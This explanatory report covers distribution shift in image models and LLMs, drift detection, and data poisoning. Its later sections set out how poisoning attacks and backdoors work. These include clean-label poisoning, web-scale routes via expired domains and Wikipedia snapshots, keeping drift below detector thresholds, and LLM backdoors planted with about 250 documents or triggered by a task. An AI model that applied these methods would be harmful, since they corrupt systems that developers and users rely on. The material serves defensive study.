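For language models, drift comes from new users and new habits. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied it with WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned (further trained) three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on requests from one period, group of users or place, together with the answers OpenAI's models had given. They then tested each model on requests from a later period, another group or another place.

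GPT-4o judged whether each model's answer was better than one from the same base model fine-tuned on data that included or matched the new setting. It did not score answers as right or wrong. The table also gives a MAUVE score, which measures how similar the two sets of requests are. Random samples of the same collection score 0.96.

| What changed | Similarity of requests | Older or outside model lost | It won | Tie |
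|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The study's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the mean of the three loss rates. The judge preferred the rival's answer in 73% of comparisons on average, but the rival may have been only a little better each time, so the figure doesn't mean that quality dropped by 73%.

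Time had a small effect in these figures, with the older model losing 44% of comparisons and winning 37%, but the effect grew as the gap between training and use lengthened. The test design may partly explain why the effect was small. In the tests over time, the rival model trained on everything up to and including the new month, so much of its data came from the same period as the older model's. In the other two tests, the rival trained only on data from the new group or place. This difference would help explain why the loss rate was twice as high for user groups, even though their requests were at least as similar as those from different months. The time row therefore probably understates the value of fresh data, and we can learn little by comparing it with the other rows.

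Seegmiller and Preum also read 30 pairs of requests for each kind of change. Later requests tended to be longer and to include more instructions about format, apparently because people had learned what the models could do. Heavy users often reused the same template. A company with a small customer-service model is likely to see similar changes. The results are weaker evidence about the largest general-purpose models, which have far more varied training.

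### Accuracy on the line

For many image models, a simple relation predicts accuracy after a shift from accuracy before it. This relation first became clear in an experiment where almost nothing had changed.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They took photographs uploaded to the same website at around the same time as the originals, and had crowd workers check them under the same instructions. Every model was less accurate on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

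The newest models gained slightly more on the new photographs than on the old ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. This is evidence against the suspicion that a decade of competition had tuned models to the particular photographs in the old test, because the newest models would then have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they chose only the easiest photographs from their candidates, scores returned almost to their original level. A model's score can therefore fall by 11 points because different people picked the test images, even if the model has not become outdated. A gap between laboratory and field scores may have the same cause, so the gap alone does not establish drift.

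The old and new accuracies fell close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this holds more widely, using over 3,000 trained models and a variety of shifts. Some of the shifts came from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of changes that occur outside the laboratory. Miller and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy after the shift against its ordinary accuracy. They stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, where accuracies bunch together, which made the lines straighter.

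In one of the WILDS tasks, models learn to classify satellite images from 2002 to 2013, then are tested on images from 2016 to 2018 and scored on the region of the world where they do worst. The 162 models fell on a line with an R² of 0.984, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For the new ImageNet photographs, the R² was 0.996. Old methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same lines as deep networks, at least on the smaller image sets. More training data of the same kind, longer training and different settings moved a model along its line but not off it. This is far more regular than one would expect from the limit of Ben-David and colleagues, which does not predict where below it models will fall.

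The line gives a fair way to ask whether a model copes well with a shift. A model can do better on shifted data just because it is better at everything. Its effective robustness is what remains after subtracting that:

effective robustness of f = acc_Q(f) − β(acc_P(f))

Here acc_P(f) and acc_Q(f) are the model's accuracies on the training and deployment distributions, and β is the accuracy on Q that the line predicts for a model with that accuracy on P. Take two of the models from the ImageNet test:

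| Model | Old photographs | New photographs | The line predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | +0.3 points |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% | +0.4 points |

PNASNet is 5 points more accurate than ResNet-152 on the new photographs, so a buyer should prefer it. But both models fall on the line, within the margin of error, so PNASNet is not especially resistant to the change. A method such as adversarial training would count as a remedy for shift in its own right only if it lifted models above the line.

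Some shifts show no linear relation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues found no such relation on the tissue images that Guan and Zhou later used. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% on a new one. The spread remained after averaging over ten training runs, so the random seed doesn't fully explain it. Strong data augmentation (training on artificially varied copies of the images) narrowed it considerably. Adding random noise to images also broke the relation, while fog and changes in brightness mostly preserved it. The ranking of the malware detectors also changed over 24 months, which would not happen if their scores followed a single rising line. A team that chooses its launcher finder by held-out score alone is assuming that the relation holds for its own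 shift.

### Does broader pretraining reduce the loss?

Most developers now start from a model already trained on a large, general dataset, and this pretraining could help with distribution shift in two ways. It could raise accuracy on both the original and the shifted data, which moves the model up the line, or it could raise accuracy on the shifted data by more than the line predicts. Miller and colleagues found that the effect depended on the task. On the satellite images, models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. On photographs of wildlife from new camera traps, the pretrained models followed a clearly different line. On the tissue images, pretraining did not make the results any more predictable.

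Those results date from 2021, and pretraining has grown a lot since. The evidence from 2026 is still mixed. PathGen-CLIP was trained on 1.6 million pathology images, but it still did much worse at one hospital and slightly better at another. SARATR-X, the pretrained radar network in Shaya's tests, did worse in new scenes than the ordinary network. Citing EarthShift, a 2026 benchmark for models of the Earth's surface, Almansour and Tonguz say that even models pretrained for this field may handle one form of shift well and another badly.

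The paper's table shows a possible sign of effective robustness: the vision transformer beat ResNet-18 by only 0.4 points on the ordinary test but by 5 points on AID. All three networks in the table started from ImageNet pretraining, so the difference is better evidence about the type and size of network than about the breadth of its data. Three models are also too few to fit a line relating the two scores, and because all of them score about 98% on the ordinary test, a small error in those scores would change where the line goes.

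In the tests with changing prompts, having the wrong fine-tuning data hurt the larger model about as much as the smaller one. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 45% of its comparisons over time, and the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family lost 44%. Each model was compared with another of its own size, so the larger model could still have given better answers than the smaller one in every setting.

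More varied training data can also improve a detector's accuracy on some malware while reducing it on other malware. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added ERMDS, a set of malware with obfuscated (disguised) code, to a detector's training data. The detector got better at recognising similar obfuscated samples but worse on SOREL-20M, a broader collection.

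## Can drift be detected in time, and told apart from an attack?

If correct answers arrive soon after the model's predictions, an operator can watch for drift by tracking the model's error rate. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, survey more than a dozen drift detectors, many of which work this way. One of them, the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), counts the examples between one mistake and the next. When mistakes start to get closer together, the system saves recent examples, and if the trend continues, it replaces the model with one trained on them.

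Operators often learn the correct answers too late to detect drift by checking the model's accuracy. A lender, to use an example from Leest and colleagues, finds out only months after making a loan whether the borrower has defaulted. In intelligence work, operators may never learn whether there was a launcher under a piece of netting, because nobody visits the site to check. They then have only the model's inputs and outputs to work with.

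### Testing whether the inputs have changed

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two sets of inputs on one number, such as the average brightness of a crop. For every brightness level t, the operator works out the share of archive crops at or below t and the share of this week's crops at or below t. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over t of |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|

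If 40% of the archive crops and 47% of the new crops have a brightness of 100 or less, D is at least 0.07.

Two random samples from the same source also differ a little, so the operator needs a critical gap that D would exceed only 5% of the time if nothing had changed. With n crops in each sample, the critical gap is about 1.36 × √(2/n). The last column below shows how much brighter the new crops would have to be, on a scale of 0 to 255, for the true gap to equal the critical gap. It assumes that brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40.

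| Crops on each side | Critical gap | Equivalent rise in brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 6 levels |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 2 levels |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.6 levels |

No analyst would notice a rise of 0.6 levels, and it would probably change very few of the model's answers. An agency that processes 100,000 crops a week would still get an alarm at least half the time. The alarm would be statistically correct, since the distribution has changed, but real distributions nearly always change by that much.

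Testing many features adds false alarms. The pathology model that Guan and Zhou studied turns each image into 512 numbers. Testing each number at the 5% level would produce about 26 alarms per batch even if nothing had changed. Operators can make each test stricter, but then they miss more real changes.

Other tests compare whole inputs at once. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a function that gives a high value for two similar images and a low value for two different ones. The operator averages it over pairs of old images, pairs of new images, and mixed pairs:

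MMD² = average(old, old) + average(new, new) − 2 × average(old, new)

If the old and new images come from the same source, the three averages are about equal, so the result is close to zero. A third option is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones, which is also how developers estimate the divergence term in Ben-David and colleagues' limit.

None of these tests can detect pure concept shift. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out, in the context of network attacks, that a change can make the model's decision rule wrong without changing the distribution of the data. If the correct label for the same login record changes from "intruder" to "employee", comparing login records will not show it.

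Tests also need enough data. Almansour and Tonguz used their aerial pictures to compare drift detectors from two open-source libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML. They grouped pictures from a new collection into windows of 16, 32 or 64 and measured the share of windows in which each detector found a shift. Larger windows generally gave better detection. With ResNet-18 and the UC Merced pictures, an Alibi-Detect method related to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did well even with windows of 16, while NannyML's Hellinger distance detected few shifts at that size. The ranking of detectors changed with the network and the collection.

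By the formula, when an operator compares 16 pictures with a very large archive, the critical gap for a single feature is about a third, so only a drastic change stands out. Collecting more pictures takes time, which a drone in flight may not have. Almansour and Tonguz also tried methods that judge each picture separately. These took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per picture, but their AUC for telling new pictures from familiar ones was only 0.71 to 0.77.

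### Large shifts that do no harm

The networks lost accuracy on both new collections of aerial pictures, so that comparison could not show whether the detectors also raise alarms over harmless changes. The five-hospital pathology study could, because the model did much worse at the fourth hospital but not at the fifth. By MMD and one other common measure, images from both hospitals were about 25 times as far from the baseline as ordinary batches of baseline images were. Engineers who relied on the measure that did separate the two hospitals would have investigated the fifth first, even though the model did much worse at the fourth.

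A drift score measures how far the inputs have moved, but not in which direction. A new scanner might make every image bluer, which does no harm if the model ignores colour. A much smaller change could move tumour images across the model's decision boundary, changing its answers.

Guan and Zhou found a better signal in the model's outputs. At the baseline hospitals, the model gave most normal images a tumour probability near 0 and most tumour images one near 1. At the fourth hospital the probabilities bunched around 0.5, and at the fifth they stayed well apart. To put a number on this, write p for the tumour probability of an image:

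confidence index = 2 × the average of |p − 0.5|

The index can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. It is 0.6 for a model that outputs either 0.2 or 0.8 for every image, and 0.06 for one that outputs either 0.47 or 0.53. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 in every batch from the fourth hospital and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 in every batch from the fifth.

This is promising, but the evidence comes from only two hospitals, and every batch was half tumour images. In practice the mix changes, and the index can rise only because easy normal images have become more common. The index would also fail for a model that gives wrong answers with high confidence, like the missile program in the Air Force test.

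Operators can also run a two-sample test on the model's outputs. The detector that finds 90% of targets and raises a false alarm on 5% of other images flags 47.5% of images when half of them show a target, but only about 6% when 1% do. An output test would quickly catch that drop, but the operator would not know whether the launchers had left or the detector had stopped recognising them.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

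Confidence scores can also be used to estimate accuracy. Suppose the launcher finder's answers on archive crops were right 99% of the time when its confidence was above 95%, and 70% of the time otherwise. If 60% of this week's answers have confidence above 95%, the estimated accuracy is 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 70% = 87.4%, provided the 99% and 70% still hold.

Leest and colleagues tackle a different weakness, the one that made importance weighting fail when a data fault looked like a fall in listening. In their method, counterfactual model testing, the operator works out how the model would have done on old, labelled records if those records had come from today's customers and gone through today's faults. There are four steps:

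1. Check the data pipeline's own logs for faults, such as failed table lookups or out-of-date snapshots.
2. Reproduce each fault on the old records. If age is missing from 60% of today's records, delete it from 60% of the old ones and fill the gaps the way the live system does.
3. Weight the old records to match today's customers, using only fields that the faults have not affected.
4. Run the model on the altered records and score it against the known answers.

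Leest and colleagues tried this on twelve benchmark tasks and three datasets with dates, adding simulated faults to real data. The table shows the error in each accuracy estimate, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data.

| Method | Benchmark tasks | Music service | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changed | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
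| Reproduce the fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Reproduce the fault and reweight | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The full method was usually the best, but when the researchers measured F1 instead of accuracy on the loan data, assuming that nothing had changed gave the smallest error.

They also followed the music-service model through twelve simulated weeks of deployment, in which labels took 37 days to arrive. In week 6 a lookup of customer profiles failed for a substantial share of records, but fixing it would have gained little. A wrong mapping of payment types did more damage, which is further evidence that the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. In week 8 the method missed a sharp fall in performance that came as the share of customers cancelling nearly doubled. The cause is unknown, but the fall was in the real data before the researchers added any faults.

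In the main experiments, the researchers also gave the method information about which faults were present. Real faults can go unnoticed, and the estimates got worse when the researchers withheld some of this information. All the data were tables, where an engineer can reproduce a fault by, for example, blanking out the age field in a customer record. A satellite crop has no field for snow, so applying the method to images would need a different way of reproducing the change.

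### Does an abrupt change mean an attack?

When an alarm is real and accuracy has fallen, the operator still has to decide whether to retrain the model or call the security team. According to May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies, gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change more likely means that someone is trying to compromise the model, because attackers often want a quick and large effect.

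As a statement about likelihood, this may be right, but it gives an operator less than it seems to. Suppose that a model undergoes 20 noticeable changes, one of them an attack. Say that 80% of attacks are abrupt and only 30% of natural changes are. On average there would be 0.8 abrupt attacks and 5.7 abrupt natural changes, so an abrupt change would have about a 12% chance of being an attack. That is more than the 5% for changes in general, and a reason to investigate, but seven in eight abrupt changes would still be innocent. (These numbers are invented. Nobody seems to have measured the real ones.)

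Examples of sudden natural change are easy to find. One of the guidance's examples of drift, the switch from miles to kilometres, raises every recorded distance by 61% at once. Korycki and Krawczyk give the example of sudden damage to one sensor in a network. Fernández-Narro and colleagues name the COVID-19 pandemic as an abrupt disruption of health data, so a hospital that followed the rule in March 2020 would have suspected an attack.

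Slow attacks are the more serious problem, because the rule would lead an operator to dismiss them. Korycki and Krawczyk describe incremental drift as a mixture of an old distribution and a new one, in which the share of the new one grows steadily:

(1 − α) · P + α · Q

If an attacker slowly raises the share of poisoned data, the training mixture has this same form, with the attacker's distribution in place of Q. A detector that uses only the data cannot determine whether an attacker caused the shift.

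An attacker can also keep each step too small to notice. Suppose an operator compares 1,000 crops from this week with 1,000 from last week, and a gap above 0.061 raises an alarm. An attacker who moves the distribution by 0.01 a week would cause few alarms beyond the usual false ones, but after 30 weeks the total gap would be 0.3. Comparing each week with a fixed archive would probably expose the change within a couple of months, but it would also raise an alarm every winter.

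*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found that in four test environments, which included simulated robots, the detection rate jumped from about 0% to about 100% as the drift grew stronger. Every detector showed this jump, but the drift strength at which it happened depended on the detector and the environment. An attacker who can estimate that strength can keep the drift below it.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) studied a detector that learned to predict sensor readings, such as the water level in a tank, and raised an alert when the actual readings differed too much from its predictions. As a precaution, the operator retrained it only on data that had caused no alert, so only gradual changes could get in. The study reports that an attacker could still teach the detector to accept a particular false reading without much effect on normal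 operation. However, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), which tested a similar detector, argues that such systems are fairly robust to poisoning.

Most drift detectors were not built to tell drift from an attack. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) observed that most of them treat drift as independent of the deployed model, whereas an attacker chooses changes based on what that model does. Korycki and Krawczyk concluded in 2020 that existing detectors could not tell real drift from drift faked by an attacker, and proposed a detector that they reported to be more robust. *Online AutoML* (2026) ran the drift detector EDDM on data from networks of connected devices after flipping some of the labels. The drift alarms showed no clear overlap with the flipped examples, and the paper warns against treating an alarm as proof of poisoning.

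### Why a backdoor can leave no drift signal

Drift monitoring is even less useful against a backdoor. If the launcher finder has learned that a striped tarpaulin means "no launcher", but no striped tarpaulin appears in ordinary traffic, then the inputs are the same as they would have been without the attack. If the attack is well made, the outputs and the error rate are almost the same too, so neither a two-sample test nor an accuracy estimate can detect it.

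The signal stays tiny even when the opponent uses the backdoor. If 3 of this week's 10,000 crops show a launcher under a striped tarpaulin, they can change the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap by at most 0.0003, and the critical gap is 0.019. The original poisoning would probably have escaped the same test, because 100 planted crops among 10,000 can move the gap by at most 0.01.

Detectors that examine inputs one by one have a better chance. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied a system in which a drift detector picks out the most unfamiliar files for a human analyst. To succeed, an attacker had to fool the malware classifier and also keep the file off the analyst's list. With some detectors, larger changes to the file or more poisoned training examples made the attack less successful, because the altered files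 began to look unfamiliar. Many attacks still got past both the classifier and the detector.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

The shape of a change gives little evidence of its cause, so an operator needs evidence from outside the data stream. The most direct is provenance, a record of where each item came from and who has changed it. The NSA recommends keeping this record in a signed, append-only log and giving each file a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If accuracy fell when a new satellite came into service, and the hashes and signatures are in order, drift is the more likely explanation. If most of the odd image crops came from one outside contributor, the security team should investigate that contributor first. A hash only shows that a file has not changed since it was hashed, so it does not protect against an image that was false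 from the start.

Trusted labels show whether the model is failing, and on what. An analyst who labels 200 randomly chosen new crops can measure an error rate of 19% to within about 5 or 6 points, which is enough to rule out the original 4.35%. The analyst should label from the images alone, because an outsider could have supplied any existing labels. If the errors are spread across all the snowy crops, the weather is a plausible cause. Errors that cluster on one odd object, or always favour the same wrong answer, deserve a closer look. But if only 1% of crops show a launcher, a random sample of 200 will contain about two, so the analyst also has to search for crops that are likely to show one.

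Replaying archived data can show which part of the system changed. The operator keeps a sealed set of old images with known answers and runs it through the current system. If the score is the same as before, the cause probably lies in the new inputs. If the score has dropped, the operator can run the previous version of the model on the same images. If the old version scores normally, the problem probably arose in the latest round of training, where poisoned data may have entered, although a mistake in retraining would look the same. If the old version also scores lower than before, the fault is more likely in the software that prepares the images. These runs will not reveal a backdoor unless the archive contains its trigger.

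## How does poisoned training data change a model?

Poisoning works because training treats a false example like a true one. Attackers have three main aims. They may want to lower accuracy overall, for example so that analysts stop trusting the launcher finder. They may want an error on one chosen input, such as next week's picture of a particular base, while leaving every other answer correct. Or they may want a backdoor, like the one with the striped tarpaulin. A backdoor is more flexible than an error on one chosen input because the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which picture will matter, but someone has to get the trigger into that picture. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, call poisoning that causes general damage an availability attack and poisoning that causes only specific errors an integrity attack.

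### One false record and a fitted line

Suppose a clinic predicts the weekly dose of a medicine from a patient score between 1 and 10. It has ten genuine records, one for each score, and the right dose is always 5 mg per point. The clinic fits a line by least squares, which means choosing a and b to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (a + b · scoreᵢ − doseᵢ)²

The genuine records give a perfect fit. An attacker then adds a single record with a dose of zero.

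| False record | Fitted line | Dose at score 1 | Dose at score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 × score | 5 mg | 50 mg |
| Score 5, dose 0 | 5.1 × score − 3.0 | 2.1 mg | 48.4 mg |
| Score 10, dose 0 | 3.0 × score + 7.4 | 10.4 mg | 37.2 mg |

With the false record at score 10, the original line would miss it by 50 mg and the sum of squared errors would be 2,500. Tilting the line reduces the sum to about 1,860, so least squares selects the tilted line, even though it is now wrong for all ten genuine patients. A false record at the end of the range tilts the line much more than one near the middle, which mostly lowers the whole line a little.

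A serious attacker would calculate which false records do the most damage. Write D for the genuine data, D_p for the poison and θ for the model's parameters. The attacker's problem has two levels:

choose D_p to maximise the harm done by θ*, where θ* minimises the training loss on D and D_p together

This is hard because every change to the poison changes the outcome of training, and the attacker has to predict that outcome.

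### The warfarin experiments

Jagielski and colleagues tested poisoning on real records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner. Too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots. They poisoned 20% of the training set and compared the model's predicted doses before and after. With LASSO, a common form of linear regression, the dose changed by at least 139% for half the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. When they poisoned 8% of the set, the median change was 75%. No patient received a dose from the poisoned model.

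Few attackers could supply a fifth of a medical dataset. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) used a more realistic 2%, because the warfarin dataset had 59 contributors, who supplied an average of 1.7% each. The attacker knew nothing about the model and had only a similar, smaller dataset. The median error across seven kinds of model rose by 29%, and the share of patients with a dose within 20% of the right one fell by about 21%. Huber regression, one of the seven, limits the influence of large errors and was almost unaffected.

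### From false labels to correct ones

Much of this research goes back to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012). A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest gap it can find, so only the examples along the edges of the gap determine the boundary. Biggio and colleagues calculated where an attacker who knew the algorithm and all of its training data could place a false example to raise the error most. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single false example raised the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%.

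In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed how an attacker could do harm without lowering the test score. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network. A malicious trainer can return a network that has state-of-the-art accuracy on the customer's validation samples but misbehaves on inputs the trainer has chosen. Such a trainer has far more control than an attacker who can only add examples to a dataset.

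A careful reviewer can spot a false label, but in clean-label poisoning the labels look correct. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, altered training images so that the network would later misclassify one chosen picture. To a person, a poison image still shows what its label says, but the network computes features for it that resemble those of the chosen picture. The network therefore learns to give that picture the poison's label. One poison image was enough when the victim reused an existing network (transfer learning), and about 50 made the attack reliable when the victim trained the whole network.

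*MetaPoison* (2020) then reported the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from random starting values. Earlier researchers had concluded that neural networks resisted poisoning better than other methods, partly because the two-level problem was too hard to solve for neural networks. An analyst could therefore recheck all 10,000 labels for the launcher finder, find every one correct, and still have a poisoned collection.

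### Why a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact

A simplified launcher finder shows how a backdoor forms. Let s(x) be its score for everything in a crop except the trigger, and let t be 1 if the striped tarpaulin is present and 0 if it is not. The model adds them up:

z = s(x) + v · t, with confidence in "launcher" = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

On clean crops t is 0, so v has no effect on the model's answers. However many clean crops there are, training sets v entirely from the poisoned ones, which pair the tarpaulin with "no launcher". Suppose a clear launcher has s(x) = 4 and training sets v to −8. The model is then 98% confident of a launcher without the tarpaulin and 2% confident with it. Its accuracy on clean crops is exactly what it would have been without the attack.

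A backdoor is thus a shortcut feature that the attacker supplies. Unlike a natural shortcut, such as the metal token on the hospital X-rays, it stays out of ordinary data until the attacker adds it. The trigger need not be a visible object. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists imperceptible image patterns, particular words, whole sentences and writing styles among known triggers.

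Real networks use the same parameters to process clean and poisoned inputs. A backdoor can therefore slightly reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and later training on clean data can gradually remove the backdoor.

### How poison reaches web-scale data

All these experiments assume that the attacker can get examples into the training set. This can be easy in cyber defence. Jagielski and colleagues point out that threat-detection models need regular updates with new signs of attack, and that defenders collect some of these from sites such as VirusTotal, where attackers can also submit material.

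*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to poison data from the open web. The first is to buy lapsed domains, which the NSA warns about. This works because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and whoever trains a model downloads the images later, perhaps years later. The buyer can replace the images but not the captions, so they can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

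The other route is to edit Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. The snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before it is copied. Even if a volunteer removes the edit an hour later, it stays in the snapshot.

NSA's 2025 guidance takes its figures for both routes from this work, and they hold up with some qualifications:

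| NSA's figure | What Carlini and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| As little as $60, for example for COYO-700M | $60 a year buys control of at least 0.01% of the images in COYO-700M or LAION-400M, at 2023 prices |
| Roughly $1,000 in many instances | At least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset (their table gives slightly lower shares) |
| As much as 6.5% of Wikipedia | An estimate for the English edition, assuming no edit limits or bans |

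Carlini and colleagues tested whether controlling a small share of a dataset's pictures is enough to change a model. They picked 1,000 pictures from LAION-400M, far fewer than the roughly 40,000 that make up 0.01% of it. The domains hosting those pictures would have cost $1,000 in total to buy. They replaced the pictures in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen image the wrong label they wanted.

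The evidence for the Wikipedia figure is weaker. The NSA writes that analysis "demonstrated" it, but Carlini and colleagues did not edit Wikipedia. They calculated the figure from when past snapshots were taken and how long past edits survived. They expected editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker below it, but they also allowed only one attempt per article. The same calculation gave up to 25.3% for some other languages.

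Six of the datasets now come with hashes of their images, so a downloader who checks the hashes can reject a swapped image.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

How much poison does a large language model need? Researchers used to answer with a percentage, such as 0.1% of the training data, which made big models look safe because they train on so much text. In October 2025 a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in the largest experiments of their kind up to then. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter:

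| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and dataset size, they randomly mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained three copies with each number, which makes 72 models. Each poisoned document was a passage of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise.

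The attack was judged by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no protection. At the older benchmark of 0.1% of the training data, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to poison it.

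The toy launcher finder suggests one reason. If clean examples say nothing about the trigger, they don't push back against what the model learns from the poison, so the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. (This is a simplification. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, and they leave the question open.)

Other experiments in the study support the result. The researchers resumed training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made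 little difference, which casts doubt on NSA's advice to outnumber poisoned samples with clean ones.

The results apply to narrow behaviours. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during the first stage of training, and a subtler behaviour, such as planting a security flaw only in certain code, might take more poisoned examples. The largest model in the study is small compared with today's leading models. The researchers also did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

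The experiments also started with the poison already in the training data. A developer's filters might well remove pages of gibberish, but would have more trouble with fluent text. Still, the attack needed so few poisoned documents that the Wikipedia estimate would matter even if it were far too high. The English edition has more than 6 million articles, so even a hundredth of 6.5% would let an attacker reach about 4,000 of them.

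### Poison with no trigger phrase

Many organisations fine-tune an existing language model on a small set of instructions and answers, often from a public source. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested what ten poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones do to such a model. The task itself triggers their attack, without any special phrase. For example, whenever someone asks for a poem, the model mentions a country or a year the attacker chose.

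One study fine-tuned 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters and tried 16 versions of the attack on each. With the version that worked best against each model, 11 of the 12 included the attacker's content in more than 70% of poems. The average over all versions was 38.8%. The content appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks moved by about one percentage point, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the attack.

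Some models learned a rule instead of a phrase. In one version, the ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, and the models then used an average of 39 different years. A filter that looked for the exact years in the poisoned examples would miss most of those.

The fine-tuning method affected the attack's success far more than the model's size did. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, the attack succeeded 43.1% of the time on average. With full fine-tuning, which updates all the model's parameters, the attack succeeded only 4.7% of the time. The researchers think full fine-tuning dilutes the poison's influence.

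PoisonForge covers only creative writing, and its attacks succeeded less often when the input constrained the answer more, which left less room for the attacker's content. Average success was 39% for poems written from a title of about three words, 22% for stories based on a short description of an event, and 12% for stories that had to include given facts. These results suggest that summaries would be harder to poison, for example if an attacker wanted a model that drafts summaries for an intelligence agency to keep bringing in the same country.

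### Which cases really happened?

Policy writing often mixes experiments with incidents. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a report for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists four prominent "real-world" cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose users quickly changed its behaviour in 2016; Carlini and colleagues' work on Wikipedia and LAION; the warfarin study; and the Pravda network. The second and third are laboratory demonstrations. Carlini and colleagues poisoned no public dataset, and the domains they bought returned only "not found" errors to anyone downloading images. Hershkovitz describes the warfarin case as small, targeted changes to biomedical data, but the largest effects came from poisoning a fifth of the training set, and the attack was meant to do general damage.

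Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks through expired domains by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found only one, whose new owner showed advertisements. This is some evidence that nobody had used that route against those datasets by 2022, but it doesn't cover other routes, and victims of a successful backdoor have little reason to report anything.

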